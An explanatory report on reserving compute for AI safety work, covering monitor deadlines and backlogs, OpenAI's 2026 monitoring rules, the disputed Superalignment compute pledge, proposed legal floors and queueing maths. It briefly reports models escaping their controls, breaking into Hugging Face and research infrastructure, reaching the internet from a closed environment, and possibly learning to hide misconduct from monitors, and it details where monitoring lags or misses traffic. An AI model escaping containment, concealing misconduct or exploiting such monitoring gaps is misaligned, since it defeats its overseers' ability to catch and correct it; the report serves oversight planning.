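# Reserving compute for AI safety workloads, and whether isolation holds on shared hardware

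## Which AI safety workloads need guaranteed compute, and what a guarantee promises

AI developers do most of their computing on clusters, which are large groups of networked machines containing graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic in modern AI. They use these clusters to train new models, to run finished models for customers and staff (called inference), and to run safety workloads. A safety workload is any computation that a developer does to check, test or study an AI system, from filtering a chatbot's answers to running a months-long experiment on how models learn to deceive. Reserving compute for safety means setting aside some of the cluster's capacity, through company policy or the software that assigns jobs to machines, so that safety work finishes on time whatever else the cluster has to do.

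Monitors have the clearest need for guaranteed compute. A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads another model's outputs or actions and flags problems. When the model it checks is busiest, the monitor has more transcripts to read and fewer idle GPUs to read them on. Suppose that a training run produces transcripts at a rate that 200 GPUs could just keep up with, but other jobs have left the monitor only 150. The backlog grows by 50 GPU-hours of work every hour. After 90 minutes it reaches 75 GPU-hours, so a new transcript waits half an hour while the 150 GPUs work through the backlog. After six hours the wait is two hours. Even if the monitor's judgements are excellent, they arrive too late to be of much use. The cluster may also stop the monitor altogether to make room for a higher-priority job, leaving new transcripts unread.

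### Five workloads and their deadlines

Some safety work is less sensitive to timing. The table sorts safety work into five types. Its entries are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a developer's own rules may be tighter.

| Workload | Deadline | Size of burst | Harm done by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline monitors | Seconds or less, on every action | Follows traffic from minute to minute | The agent or user stalls, or the action goes ahead unchecked |
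| After-the-fact monitors | Minutes to hours | Follows traffic, and jumps when many flags need a closer look | A harmful action continues until somebody notices |
| Pre-release evaluations | Days to weeks, depending on the launch date | Large, but known in advance | The launch slips, or the developer launches on thinner evidence |
| Incident investigations | Hours to days, with no notice | Very large and unplanned | The weakness stays open, and paused work stays paused |
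| Safety research | Weeks to months | Moderate, and easy to spread out | Little on any one day, but it accumulates |

An inline monitor must return its verdict before the monitored action proceeds. If it runs short of capacity, users and agents have to wait, so the shortage is noticed immediately. The designer must decide in advance whether an unchecked action should go through (fail open) or stop (fail closed). In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed such blocking safeguards separately from monitoring.

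An after-the-fact monitor reviews a model's actions once the model has taken them, within some delay. OpenAI monitors its training runs this way, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. One reason is that training doesn't have to wait for every investigation to finish. The other is that a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to hide its misconduct, so OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. Because the training run doesn't slow down when its monitor falls behind, the backlog can grow for hours without anyone on the training team noticing.

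Pre-release evaluations are easier to plan. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's measurements into static evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for bad behaviour. An engineer can estimate how much compute a fixed set of tests needs and reserve it. An audit's needs are harder to estimate, because each finding suggests further tests.

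Developers cannot schedule incident investigations in advance. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that outside experts guessed the investigation had used $4 million to $15 million of compute, but cautions that the true total is unknown. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly 2,800 to 10,400 GPUs running for a month. Both the estimate and the price are uncertain, but even the lower figure is far more than a developer would leave idle in case of an incident, so capacity for investigations will mostly have to come from other jobs at short notice.

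Safety research teams need a compute guarantee measured over a quarter, though they can do without one measured in seconds. Most of their experiments can wait until the night or the weekend, so they seem well suited to run as best-effort jobs, which use whatever capacity is left and which the cluster may slow or stop. But a full cluster may have no capacity left for weeks, and because no single day of waiting does visible harm, there is never a day when someone has to object.

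### OpenAI's monitoring requirement of 2026

OpenAI's rules for its own models include specific figures for some of these deadlines. In March 2026 the company said that it used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor received everything the coding agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts), and the more severe cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. Most of the missing 0.1% came from custom or local set-ups. However, METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, later found that about 10% of the traffic due for monitoring from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reported.

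OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the August requirement, which goes well beyond coding. The requirement followed the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's internal risk framework. Until then, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous. The new rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. Tools let a model run code, browse or operate other software.) For Astra, the rule also covers all inference with tools, whatever its purpose. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost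 on its new AI safety monitoring* says the rule covers all Astra inference, which is broader than OpenAI's wording.

Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to larger, more expensive automated investigators. Two separate 30-minute limits then apply. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If the flag points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour can therefore pass between the first flag and the pause even when both limits are met.

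The first clock starts only when the monitoring surfaces the activity, so time that a transcript spends waiting for a free GPU does not count. A monitor short of machines could meet its 30-minute target on every alert and still be hours behind events. By October this applied directly to the most sensitive traffic, because frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex use skipped the lightweight classifiers and went straight to a language-model reviewer, according to NDTV Profit. That reviewer ran at the end of each agent's turn and whenever an agent condensed its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

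OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors, not of the company's total compute. If the monitored inference occupies 1,000 GPUs, monitoring takes about 200 more, or one-sixth of the combined 1,200. A reinforcement learning run also uses compute to update the model, which the 20% figure's base excludes, so the overhead on the whole run is below 20%. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web noted, so outsiders cannot calculate what fraction of the fleet monitoring uses. A spokesperson said that the cost arises from internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers.

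The figure is also an average, and OpenAI added that the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. A staged system makes such variation likely. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer uses a tenth as much compute as the activity it reviews, and 2% of cases go on to an investigation that uses five times as much as the original activity. The overhead is 10% plus 2% × 500%, or 20%. If a training run goes wrong and 6% of cases need investigating, the overhead rises to 10% plus 30%, or 40%, even though the amount of activity has not changed. A developer who reserved exactly 20% would run short when more cases than usual needed investigating.

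Practice had moved on in some respects by 29 October, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that high-priority security alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert, and that some critical alerts could pause a workload automatically. In a live training run in September, a model found a way to the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This one case shows that the chain can work quickly, but not how often it does. The response also depended on people being available, and more GPUs would not have shortened the wait for them. Diario TI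 reported that false alarms made it impractical to page people day and night for everything, so only frontier training could wake a responder at any hour, and that a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes was still in development.

### Four promises under one word

Somebody who asks a cluster operator to "guarantee" compute for a monitor may receive any of four different things.

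One is an amount of capacity. A reservation is a stated amount that one user can claim whatever others demand, for instance 200 GPUs, or a fifth of the cluster's hours each month. It settles the quantity and leaves the timing open. If the monitor needs 300 GPUs on a bad day, a backlog forms while the operator keeps the promise to the letter. (OpenAI's 20% is an estimate of what monitoring consumes. It is not a reservation, though a planner might well start from it.)

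Priority, by contrast, is a rank that decides which workload goes first when capacity is short. In August, OpenAI gave its safety and alignment workloads this kind of advantage by migrating them first when it moved paused research into more secure environments. But if every GPU is busy with a job that will run until tomorrow, even the highest-ranked monitor has to wait until then, unless the operator allows preemption, which means stopping a running job to give its resources to one with higher priority. Priority also becomes less useful as more teams get the top rank.

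A monitor needs a guaranteed maximum delay, such as a verdict within two seconds or an alert within 30 minutes. This is the hardest of these promises to keep because it depends on how much work arrives as well as how much capacity is available. To be credible, the guarantee has to state the maximum load at which it holds. OpenAI aims for alerts within 30 minutes but doesn't state a load.

A guarantee can also cover performance isolation, which means that a job's speed does not depend on what neighbouring jobs are doing. Interference is the slowdown a job suffers because a neighbour uses a resource they share. Because of how the machines are built, a reservation often does not include isolation, although buyers of capacity tend to assume it does.

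### The hardware, and a reservation without isolation

A GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors, units that each carry out many calculations in parallel. The H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 132 of them in its most common server version. That version also has 80 gigabytes of GPU memory, which holds a neural network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the data the network is processing. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can travel between this memory and the multiprocessors, about 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100. A cache between them, a much smaller and faster store on the chip, keeps recently used data. When two jobs use the same cache, each can push out data that the other was about to need.

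The GPU also depends on a host processor and an interconnect. The host processor is the server's ordinary central processor. It loads the programs, prepares the text and sends the GPU its next instructions, and it usually serves several GPUs at once. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between GPUs, both within and between servers. A model too large for one GPU runs across several, which exchange results over these links at every step.

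Suppose a monitor shares an H100 with another job, and the operator reserves 66 multiprocessors for each and strictly enforces the split. The monitor is a language model with 8 billion two-byte weights, or 16 gigabytes. It writes its verdict one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each token. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes about 4.8 milliseconds, so a 200-token verdict takes just under one second. If the other job then takes half of the memory bandwidth, each token takes about 9.6 milliseconds and the verdict about 1.9 seconds. An inline monitor with a 1.5-second limit would deliver every such verdict late, even though it still has all 66 multiprocessors.

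This idealised calculation assumes that half of the multiprocessors can use the full bandwidth when the neighbour is quiet, and it leaves out the time the monitor takes to read the transcript. But the pattern holds more widely, because a reservation protects only the resources it specifies, and a job runs only as fast as its scarcest resource allows.

### Mean and tail latency

Latency is the time between a request and its answer. People most often quote the mean, which is close to useless for a monitor with a deadline. Suppose that out of 1,000 checks, 980 take half a second and 20 take 20 seconds because another workload on the same hardware was busy. The mean is only 0.89 seconds. Tail latency is the response time that only a small share of requests exceed. Engineers usually state it as a percentile, such as p99, which marks off the slowest 1% of requests. In this example, p99 is 20 seconds.

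Tail latency matters more when an agent needs many checks to finish one task. If each check independently has a 2% chance of being slow, an agent that needs 50 checks has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of being delayed by at least one slow check, even though the average check takes under a second.

In practice, slow checks are rarely independent. They cluster in busy hours, when neighbouring workloads are active and the most agents are running, so the measurement period also matters. One per cent of a 30-day month is just over seven hours, so with even traffic, a monitor could meet its p99 target for the month and still be late on every request for seven hours in a row. The word "typically" in OpenAI's 15-minute figure leaves the same gap, because it describes the usual alert and sets no limit on the slow ones. To be testable, a promise about delay must specify a percentile, a measurement period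 and a level of load.

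## Company and legal commitments to set compute aside for safety

At a large AI developer, executives decide how much compute safety work gets when they divide the company's capacity among research teams and products. This allocation is the first layer of reservation, and every other layer depends on it, including the cluster software that reserves GPUs for safety workloads. If a safety team needs 2,000 GPUs but its quota is 100, a scheduler that enforces the quota perfectly does little to help.

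Budgets are usually private and easy to change. In July 2023, OpenAI tried something different and announced a share for safety in public.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The announcement introduced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to get AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent. The plan would need a lot of compute because the team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it at very large scale. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to test whether its methods would catch them.

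In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike's comment that "20% of compute is not a small amount". (OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead of 2026 is an unrelated figure.)

OpenAI was vague about who would receive the compute. Its announcement first linked the 20% to the new Superalignment team's effort. Later, OpenAI assigned the 20% to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling up new methods for deployment. Under the first wording, a small research group could claim a fifth of the company's machines, while under the second OpenAI could also count GPUs that a product team used to apply an alignment method to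 a commercial model. Existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of ChatGPT presumably fell outside the 20%, because OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to it.

News outlets described the size of OpenAI's pledge differently. The Decoder reported it as 20% of "today's secured computing power", a fixed quantity. The South China Morning Post described it in a headline as a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, which readers could easily take to mean a fifth of whatever the company had in later years.

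### The refused requests

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. A few days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work in reporting that it had never received the compute.

According to these sources, Superalignment got its GPUs through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra GPU capacity for new projects. The sources said the team's budget never came close to 20% and senior staff routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using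 a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their vested equity, so outsiders cannot judge how close each was to the decisions. People who wanted more GPUs may also remember the refusals better than the approvals. But Leike made the central complaint under his own name, writing on X after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied publicly. In the passages Kahn quoted, they thanked Leike and called for rigorous testing and tight feedback loops, but did not dispute what he had said about compute.

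The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources thought that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over its allocation, and a reservation that depends on one person's influence is weak. The people who could make the case for this research also kept leaving. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures among OpenAI's safety researchers by August 2024, including the cofounder John Schulman.

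The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers still had to apply to top executives for computing "credits" and that the executives refused some requests. One person familiar with the company's research said that getting support became "increasingly political" for anyone outside the central teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this description and said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment. But foundational research includes work that makes models more capable, so we cannot tell from his reply how much went to safety.

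### How far the readings differ

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs when it makes the pledge and its fleet doubles every year, reaching 80,000 in the fourth year. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its fleet size with the pledge. A GPU-year is one GPU running for a year, and this company has 150,000 of them over the four years.

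| Reading of the pledge | GPUs for safety in year 1 | GPUs for safety in year 4 | Four-year total, in GPU-years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original fleet, every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original fleet, every year | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the original fleet for three years, then 17% | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 1.3% |
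| 20% of the growing fleet, every year | 2,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 | 20% |

The most generous reading gives safety 15 times as much compute as the least generous. The wording favours a fixed quantity, because "secured to date" ties the promise to what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the fleet then grows quickly, even 2,000 GPUs a year would be only 2.5% of it by the fourth year. "Secured" might also include chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received, in which case the pledge would cover a fifth of a much larger amount as the deliveries arrived.

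How we read the promise also affects what Kahn's reporting proves. His sources agreed that the team never had close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If they are right, OpenAI broke a promise to give the team 20% every year. But if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have given the team 1% and still been on schedule when it disbanded the team. Kahn reported no GPU count, so we can't check the 5% reading. And if OpenAI promised the compute to the problem, whichever team worked on it, the company has until July 2027 to use it for that work elsewhere. This defence would be technically sound, though I doubt that many people who read the announcement in 2023 understood it that way.

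### Where restricted compute went in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. The following month, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some figures on what happened to the compute, but not the overall share that went to safety.

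On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down its service for running training in containers (packaged software environments that keep programs apart), then restored it with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. From then until 6 August, most of the GPU allocation for experiments with Astra-class models went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements.

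For about two and a half weeks, safety work had most of one important category of compute. But that category had shrunk, and its runs are hard to classify because a reinforcement learning run that tests whether a new environment keeps a model contained can also make the model more capable. Anyone counting safety compute would have to decide how much of such a run, if any, to include.

OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August because of early evidence about the model's cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the allocation for other model classes rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, the increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

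For a 17.2% rise in GPUs used for other models to offset 85% of a 59.2% fall in GPUs used for Astra-class models, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many GPUs. So out of every 1,000 GPUs, about 254 were used for Astra-class models before the restriction and 746 for other models. A week later, the figures were roughly 104 and 874, so the total had fallen by only about 2%.

OpenAI took this as evidence that compute is flexible and is naturally put to other uses when new controls arrive. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treated the same figures as a measure of how little a safety restriction achieves, even in a company that wants it to work. I think that goes too far. The restriction was meant to move Astra into more secure environments, and OpenAI's total compute is a poor test of whether it did. OpenAI also did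 not say what the runs were for, so some of the 128 GPUs may have gone to safety experiments on other models.

But the episode does show why pausing one activity is a poor substitute for reserving compute for another. A pause stops one use of the GPUs but lets the company decide how to use them instead. To direct the 150 GPUs to safety research, OpenAI would have needed a separate rule giving that research first claim on them, and experiments ready to run.

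### A legal floor, and the case for incentives

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants the US government to be able to slow the most advanced AI development, partly by controlling how companies divide their compute. In the main example from its August 2026 proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

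Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because much of it serves both purposes, and a regulator usually knows less about an experiment than the company running it. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies publish, by default, the results and code of everything they ran on the safety allocation. Companies could withhold code covered by exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and researchers could ask an outside auditor to approve further redactions. The auditors would see the full records of the safety workloads and make sure that companies published any progress on capabilities.

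The argument for this test is that a company using its safety allocation to make better models would pay for all the compute and then have to give the findings to its competitors. It would do better to run those experiments on its remaining 5% and keep the results. The regulator could check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for.

The floor would start low, at perhaps 5%, so that little would be lost even if companies used all of it for capabilities work. The government would adjust the publication rules until the allocation produced useful safety work without much capabilities progress, and only then raise the floor to something like 25%. For a fleet of 80,000 GPUs, that is an increase from 4,000 to 20,000. Because the floor is a percentage, the reserved compute would also grow with the fleet, which avoids the main weakness of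 a pledge based on a fixed stock of compute.

The AI Futures Project has many doubts about its own plan, which it put together in less than a week. The most serious doubt is about the publication rule. If companies have to publish their code, they may keep their best methods out of safety experiments, and researchers would then study systems that differ from the ones the company uses. Stricter publication rules make the compute floor easier to enforce but the research less relevant, and the group is unsure how strict the rule should be. It considers it a competitive alternative to have auditors check directly that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from any capabilities findings.

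The group also expects some leakage, meaning that safety work would advance capabilities too. In modelling its proposal, it assumed that the 25% safety allocation would advance capabilities as much as spending an extra 5% of the company's compute on them directly. This would raise the effective capabilities budget from 5% of compute to 10%. Nobody has measured the leakage. If it were twice as large, the effective budget would be 15%, and the safety floor, which is meant to slow development, would slow it much less.

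The group would also prefer limits based on assessed risk to any fixed share, because a fixed share provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak and less of it later, when the group expects the danger to be greatest. A fixed share also gives a company no particular reason to withdraw a model it has caught misbehaving. But outside risk assessors would need time to develop their methods, and companies would press them for favourable verdicts. For now, the group recommends a pilot with a safety floor of 5 to 20%, mainly to work out the publication rules.

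I would add that publication suits research but not monitoring, because a monitor spends its compute reading private transcripts, many of which no company could release. The AI Futures Project recognises that better monitoring can take a lot of compute, but it discusses exempting monitoring only under a separate proposal to limit which models may help with AI research. Under the main example, a company might have to run the monitors for its internal research on the same 5% of compute as the research itself, so more monitoring would leave less compute for the research. A law based on that example would need either a separate allowance for monitoring or a way for auditors to count it without requiring publication.

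The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers incentives to a permanent floor on safety compute. It would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to safety and resilience, or to serving customers and developing new applications.

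This approach does little harm if the feared risks never appear, and it doesn't require anyone to guess the right percentage in advance. The Institute for Progress thinks the evidence on those risks is too uncertain for development to be slowed lightly. But the approach is a weak way to reserve compute for safety, because a company could comply by moving every affected GPU to paying customers, and its safety teams would gain nothing. I expect most companies would do this, since serving customers earns money, unless the incentive for safety work was larger. The institute leaves open what the best allocation would be and whether the government should try to influence it.

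### Official evaluation resources

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is less ambitious. Companies that sign the voluntary code can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter commit to giving their evaluation teams an adequate compute budget, including enough for long test runs, simultaneous runs and repeats.

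"Adequate" is hard to enforce, and the code sets no percentage, but it does tie the amount of compute to what the evaluations need. A developer could set aside a fifth of its compute for safety over a year and still leave its evaluators without enough in the two weeks before a launch. Under the code, evaluators who had to cut a test short for lack of GPUs could point to a specific shortfall. The requirement covers only evaluations, so it does little for a research team whose experiments aren't tied to a particular release.

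Government evaluators need machines that the companies they are testing do not control. When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. The institute has described this as priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute. That figure is the value of national computing programmes that many other researchers also use, so it is a poor guide to how many GPUs the institute can use on a given day.

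Even with priority, the institute may have to wait for other people's jobs to finish unless the operator allows preemption. The institute can run a model on public machines if it has the model's weights. But if a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the institute has to send its questions there, and the speed of the evaluation depends on how much capacity the developer provides.

### Making a commitment checkable

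The disputes over OpenAI's pledge could have been much shorter if the company had settled a few points at the start, including what total the percentage was taken from. A definition of that total has to cover whether it grows with the fleet, whether it includes rented machines and chips on order, and what unit it is measured in. The unit matters because Nvidia's H100 can do roughly three times as much of the arithmetic used in AI as its predecessor, the A100. If a company has 5,000 of each and gives its safety teams 2,000 A100s, they receive 20% of its GPUs but only about 10% of its arithmetic capacity.

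The period over which a commitment is measured matters for the same reason it does in a latency target. A four-year promise lets the company put off nearly everything until the end, by which time it may have disbanded the team. A quarterly or monthly minimum prevents that, although the company could still meet it by offering GPUs only at night and on weekends. That schedule may be fine for research but is useless for a monitor, so a commitment meant to cover monitors needs a minimum that holds at every hour.

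A company also has to define safety work before it can measure how much compute that work gets. OpenAI defined it by the problem to be solved, which let a very wide range of work qualify. The AI Futures Project would define it by publication, which is easier to check but fits monitoring badly. One practical answer is separate compute budgets for monitoring, evaluations and research. Otherwise, a company that needs more monitoring because its models have become more dangerous can take the compute from its safety research teams and report that the safety share has not changed.

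Somebody will also need the power to override the commitment, because an incident investigation, for example, might have to borrow GPUs from safety research. The problem in the Superalignment case, if Kahn's sources are right, was that OpenAI's leadership both made the promise and decided on each request, and answered to nobody outside. A company could require a board committee to approve any reduction, record the reason and set a date for returning the compute.

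Outsiders can't check any of this without usage records. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could publish their compute allocations voluntarily, but thinks they are unlikely to, because it isn't in their competitive interest. It would prefer to place auditors inside the companies, with access similar to a privileged employee's, and to supplement the audits with interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers. Auditors could also use network taps, devices that observe the traffic between machines, though these might expose customers' data if used carelessly.

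The records should include requests as well as usage. Suppose a company with 80,000 GPUs promises to make 10% of its GPU-hours available to safety teams every month. In a 30-day month the fleet provides 57.6 million GPU-hours, so the teams can claim 5.76 million. An auditor finds that they used 5 million, or 8.7% of the total. The company kept its promise if the teams asked for only 5 million, but broke it if they asked for 7 million and it turned down the rest. The auditor can't tell which happened without a log of refused requests.

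## How much capacity to reserve and what it costs in throughput

A company that has agreed to reserve compute for a monitor still has to decide how many GPUs to set aside. If it reserves only what the monitor uses on average, the monitor will keep falling behind. If it reserves enough for the busiest hour of the year, most of those GPUs will sit idle the rest of the time. With queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the company can calculate how much delay and idle capacity to expect from each choice in between.

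### Why queues grow as a server fills up

In this example, a single server handles one check at a time. A server here is anything that does one piece of work at a time, such as one GPU or a group of GPUs running a single copy of a model. Checks arrive at random and independently of one another. They take 1 unit of time on average, and their durations follow an exponential distribution, so most are short, a few are long, and the time already spent on a check doesn't help predict how much is left. The load, ρ, is the average number of arrivals per unit of time multiplied by the average duration, which equals the fraction of time the server is busy.

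A new check has to wait for all the checks already there, and each of those needs 1 more unit on average, including the one in progress. The mean wait W therefore equals L, the mean number of checks present. Each check stays for W + 1 units on average, so by Little's law, an arrival rate of ρ gives L = ρ(W + 1). Since L = W, this becomes W = ρ(W + 1), so W = ρ/(1 − ρ).

| Load on the server | Mean wait | Wait that 1% of checks exceed |
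|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 21.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 45.0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 91.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 459.5 |

The server clears backlogs with its spare capacity, 1 − ρ. If ten extra checks happen to arrive close together, the server needs about 50 units to clear the excess at a load of 0.8 and about 1,000 units at 0.99, and more bunches arrive in the meantime. At a load of exactly 1, the server can meet average demand but has no spare capacity to clear a backlog, so the wait grows without limit. If every check took exactly 1 unit, the mean wait would halve at every load in the table, but it would still grow without limit as the load approached 1.

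### What priority gains for the monitor

Now suppose the monitor shares its server with other work. The monitor's load is 0.2 and the background load is 0.6, and both kinds of job have exponential durations with a mean of 1 time unit. The total load is 0.8, so jobs wait 4 time units on average if the server takes them in order of arrival.

Virtamo's *Priority queues* derives the formulas for priority step by step. They start from the time left on the job in progress when a new job arrives. R is the average of that time, counted as zero when the server is idle. In this example, the server is busy 80% of the time and a running job has 1 unit of time left on average, so R is 0.8. The monitor's load is ρ₁, and the total load is ρ.

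| Rule | Monitor's mean wait | Background's mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | R/(1 − ρ) = 4 | R/(1 − ρ) = 4 |
| Priority without preemption | R/(1 − ρ₁) = 1 | R/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)) = 5 |
| Priority with preemption | ρ₁/(1 − ρ₁) = 0.25 | 5.25, including interruptions |

Without preemption, a monitor check goes ahead of every background job in the queue but must wait for the running one to finish. With preemption, it waits only for other monitor checks, as it would on a dedicated server.

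Each minute cut from the monitor's mean wait adds a fixed amount to the background's mean wait. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that the sum of each class's load times its mean wait is the same across a wide range of service orders. In the example, first come, first served gives 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and priority without preemption gives 0.2 × 1 for the monitor plus 0.6 × 5 for the background, which is also 3.2. Swapping two neighbouring jobs in the queue shows why. If a 1-minute job moves ahead of a 3-minute job, the short job waits 3 minutes less and the long one waits 1 minute more. Multiplying each change by the job's own duration gives 3 in both cases, so the changes cancel.

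Giving the monitor priority delays background jobs only slightly here because the monitor's load is small. Each check waits 3 units less, and each background job waits 1 unit more. If the loads were reversed, with 0.6 for the monitor and 0.2 for the background, the monitor would wait 2 units and the background 10.

The law assumes that the server never idles while work is waiting and that the order of service does not change how long jobs take. It covers the first two rows of the table. The preemption row also adds up to 3.2, but only because both kinds of job have durations drawn from the same exponential distribution and an interrupted job resumes where it stopped. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* also describes preemption in which the interrupted job restarts from the beginning. The server then does some of the work twice, which raises the total load and lengthens background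 jobs' wait further. The law is no longer exact with several servers.

Long background jobs make preemption much more valuable on a GPU cluster than in the table. If the background load stays at 0.6 but its jobs last 100 units each and arrive a hundredth as often, R rises from 0.8 to 60.2. Without preemption, the monitor then waits about 75 units for a check that takes 1, despite having top priority. With preemption, the wait stays at 0.25 units.

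Priority also protects the monitor when background work overloads the server. If the background load rises to 0.9, the total load is 1.1 and the background queue grows without limit. The monitor's mean wait without preemption rises only from 1 to 1.25, because the server is now always busy when a check arrives. But priority can't prevent delays caused by the monitor's own load. If that load rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the monitor's mean wait is 4 units even with preemption.

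### Square-root staffing

A large pool of servers can run much closer to full than a single server can, because its load varies much less in proportion to its size. If requests arrive independently and would keep A servers busy on average, the number in progress at any moment has a standard deviation of about √A. That is 10 (10%) for an average load of 100 and about 32 (3%) for an average load of 1,000.

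The resulting rule, which engineers call square-root staffing, is to provide n = A + β√A servers, where A is the load and β is the safety margin in units of √A. With β = 2, a load of 100 needs 120 servers and a load of 1,000 needs about 1,063. *QED (QD, ED) Queues*, lecture notes from the Technion in Israel, puts the share of requests that have to wait at about 2% (the underlying formula gives 2.7%). Those requests wait an average of 1/(n − A) of a job's duration, which is 1/20 in the smaller pool and about 1/63 in the larger one.

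Ten separate pools, each with a load of 100, need 1,200 servers in total. One shared pool with the same total load needs 1,063, or 11% fewer, because requests that would have arrived at a full pool can use servers that would have been idle in another.

An operator can use that saving in different ways, and the choice affects how often a monitor's requests have to wait. *Economies of Scale*, a table from the same university, lists the options when the load grows tenfold. The operator can keep the same chance of waiting by increasing the margin by a factor of √10. Increasing it tenfold keeps utilisation the same and almost eliminates waiting. If the operator leaves the margin at 20 servers, the share of requests that wait rises from 2 or 3% to about 40%. The average delay among waiting requests would stay the same, so someone who tracked only that figure would miss the increase.

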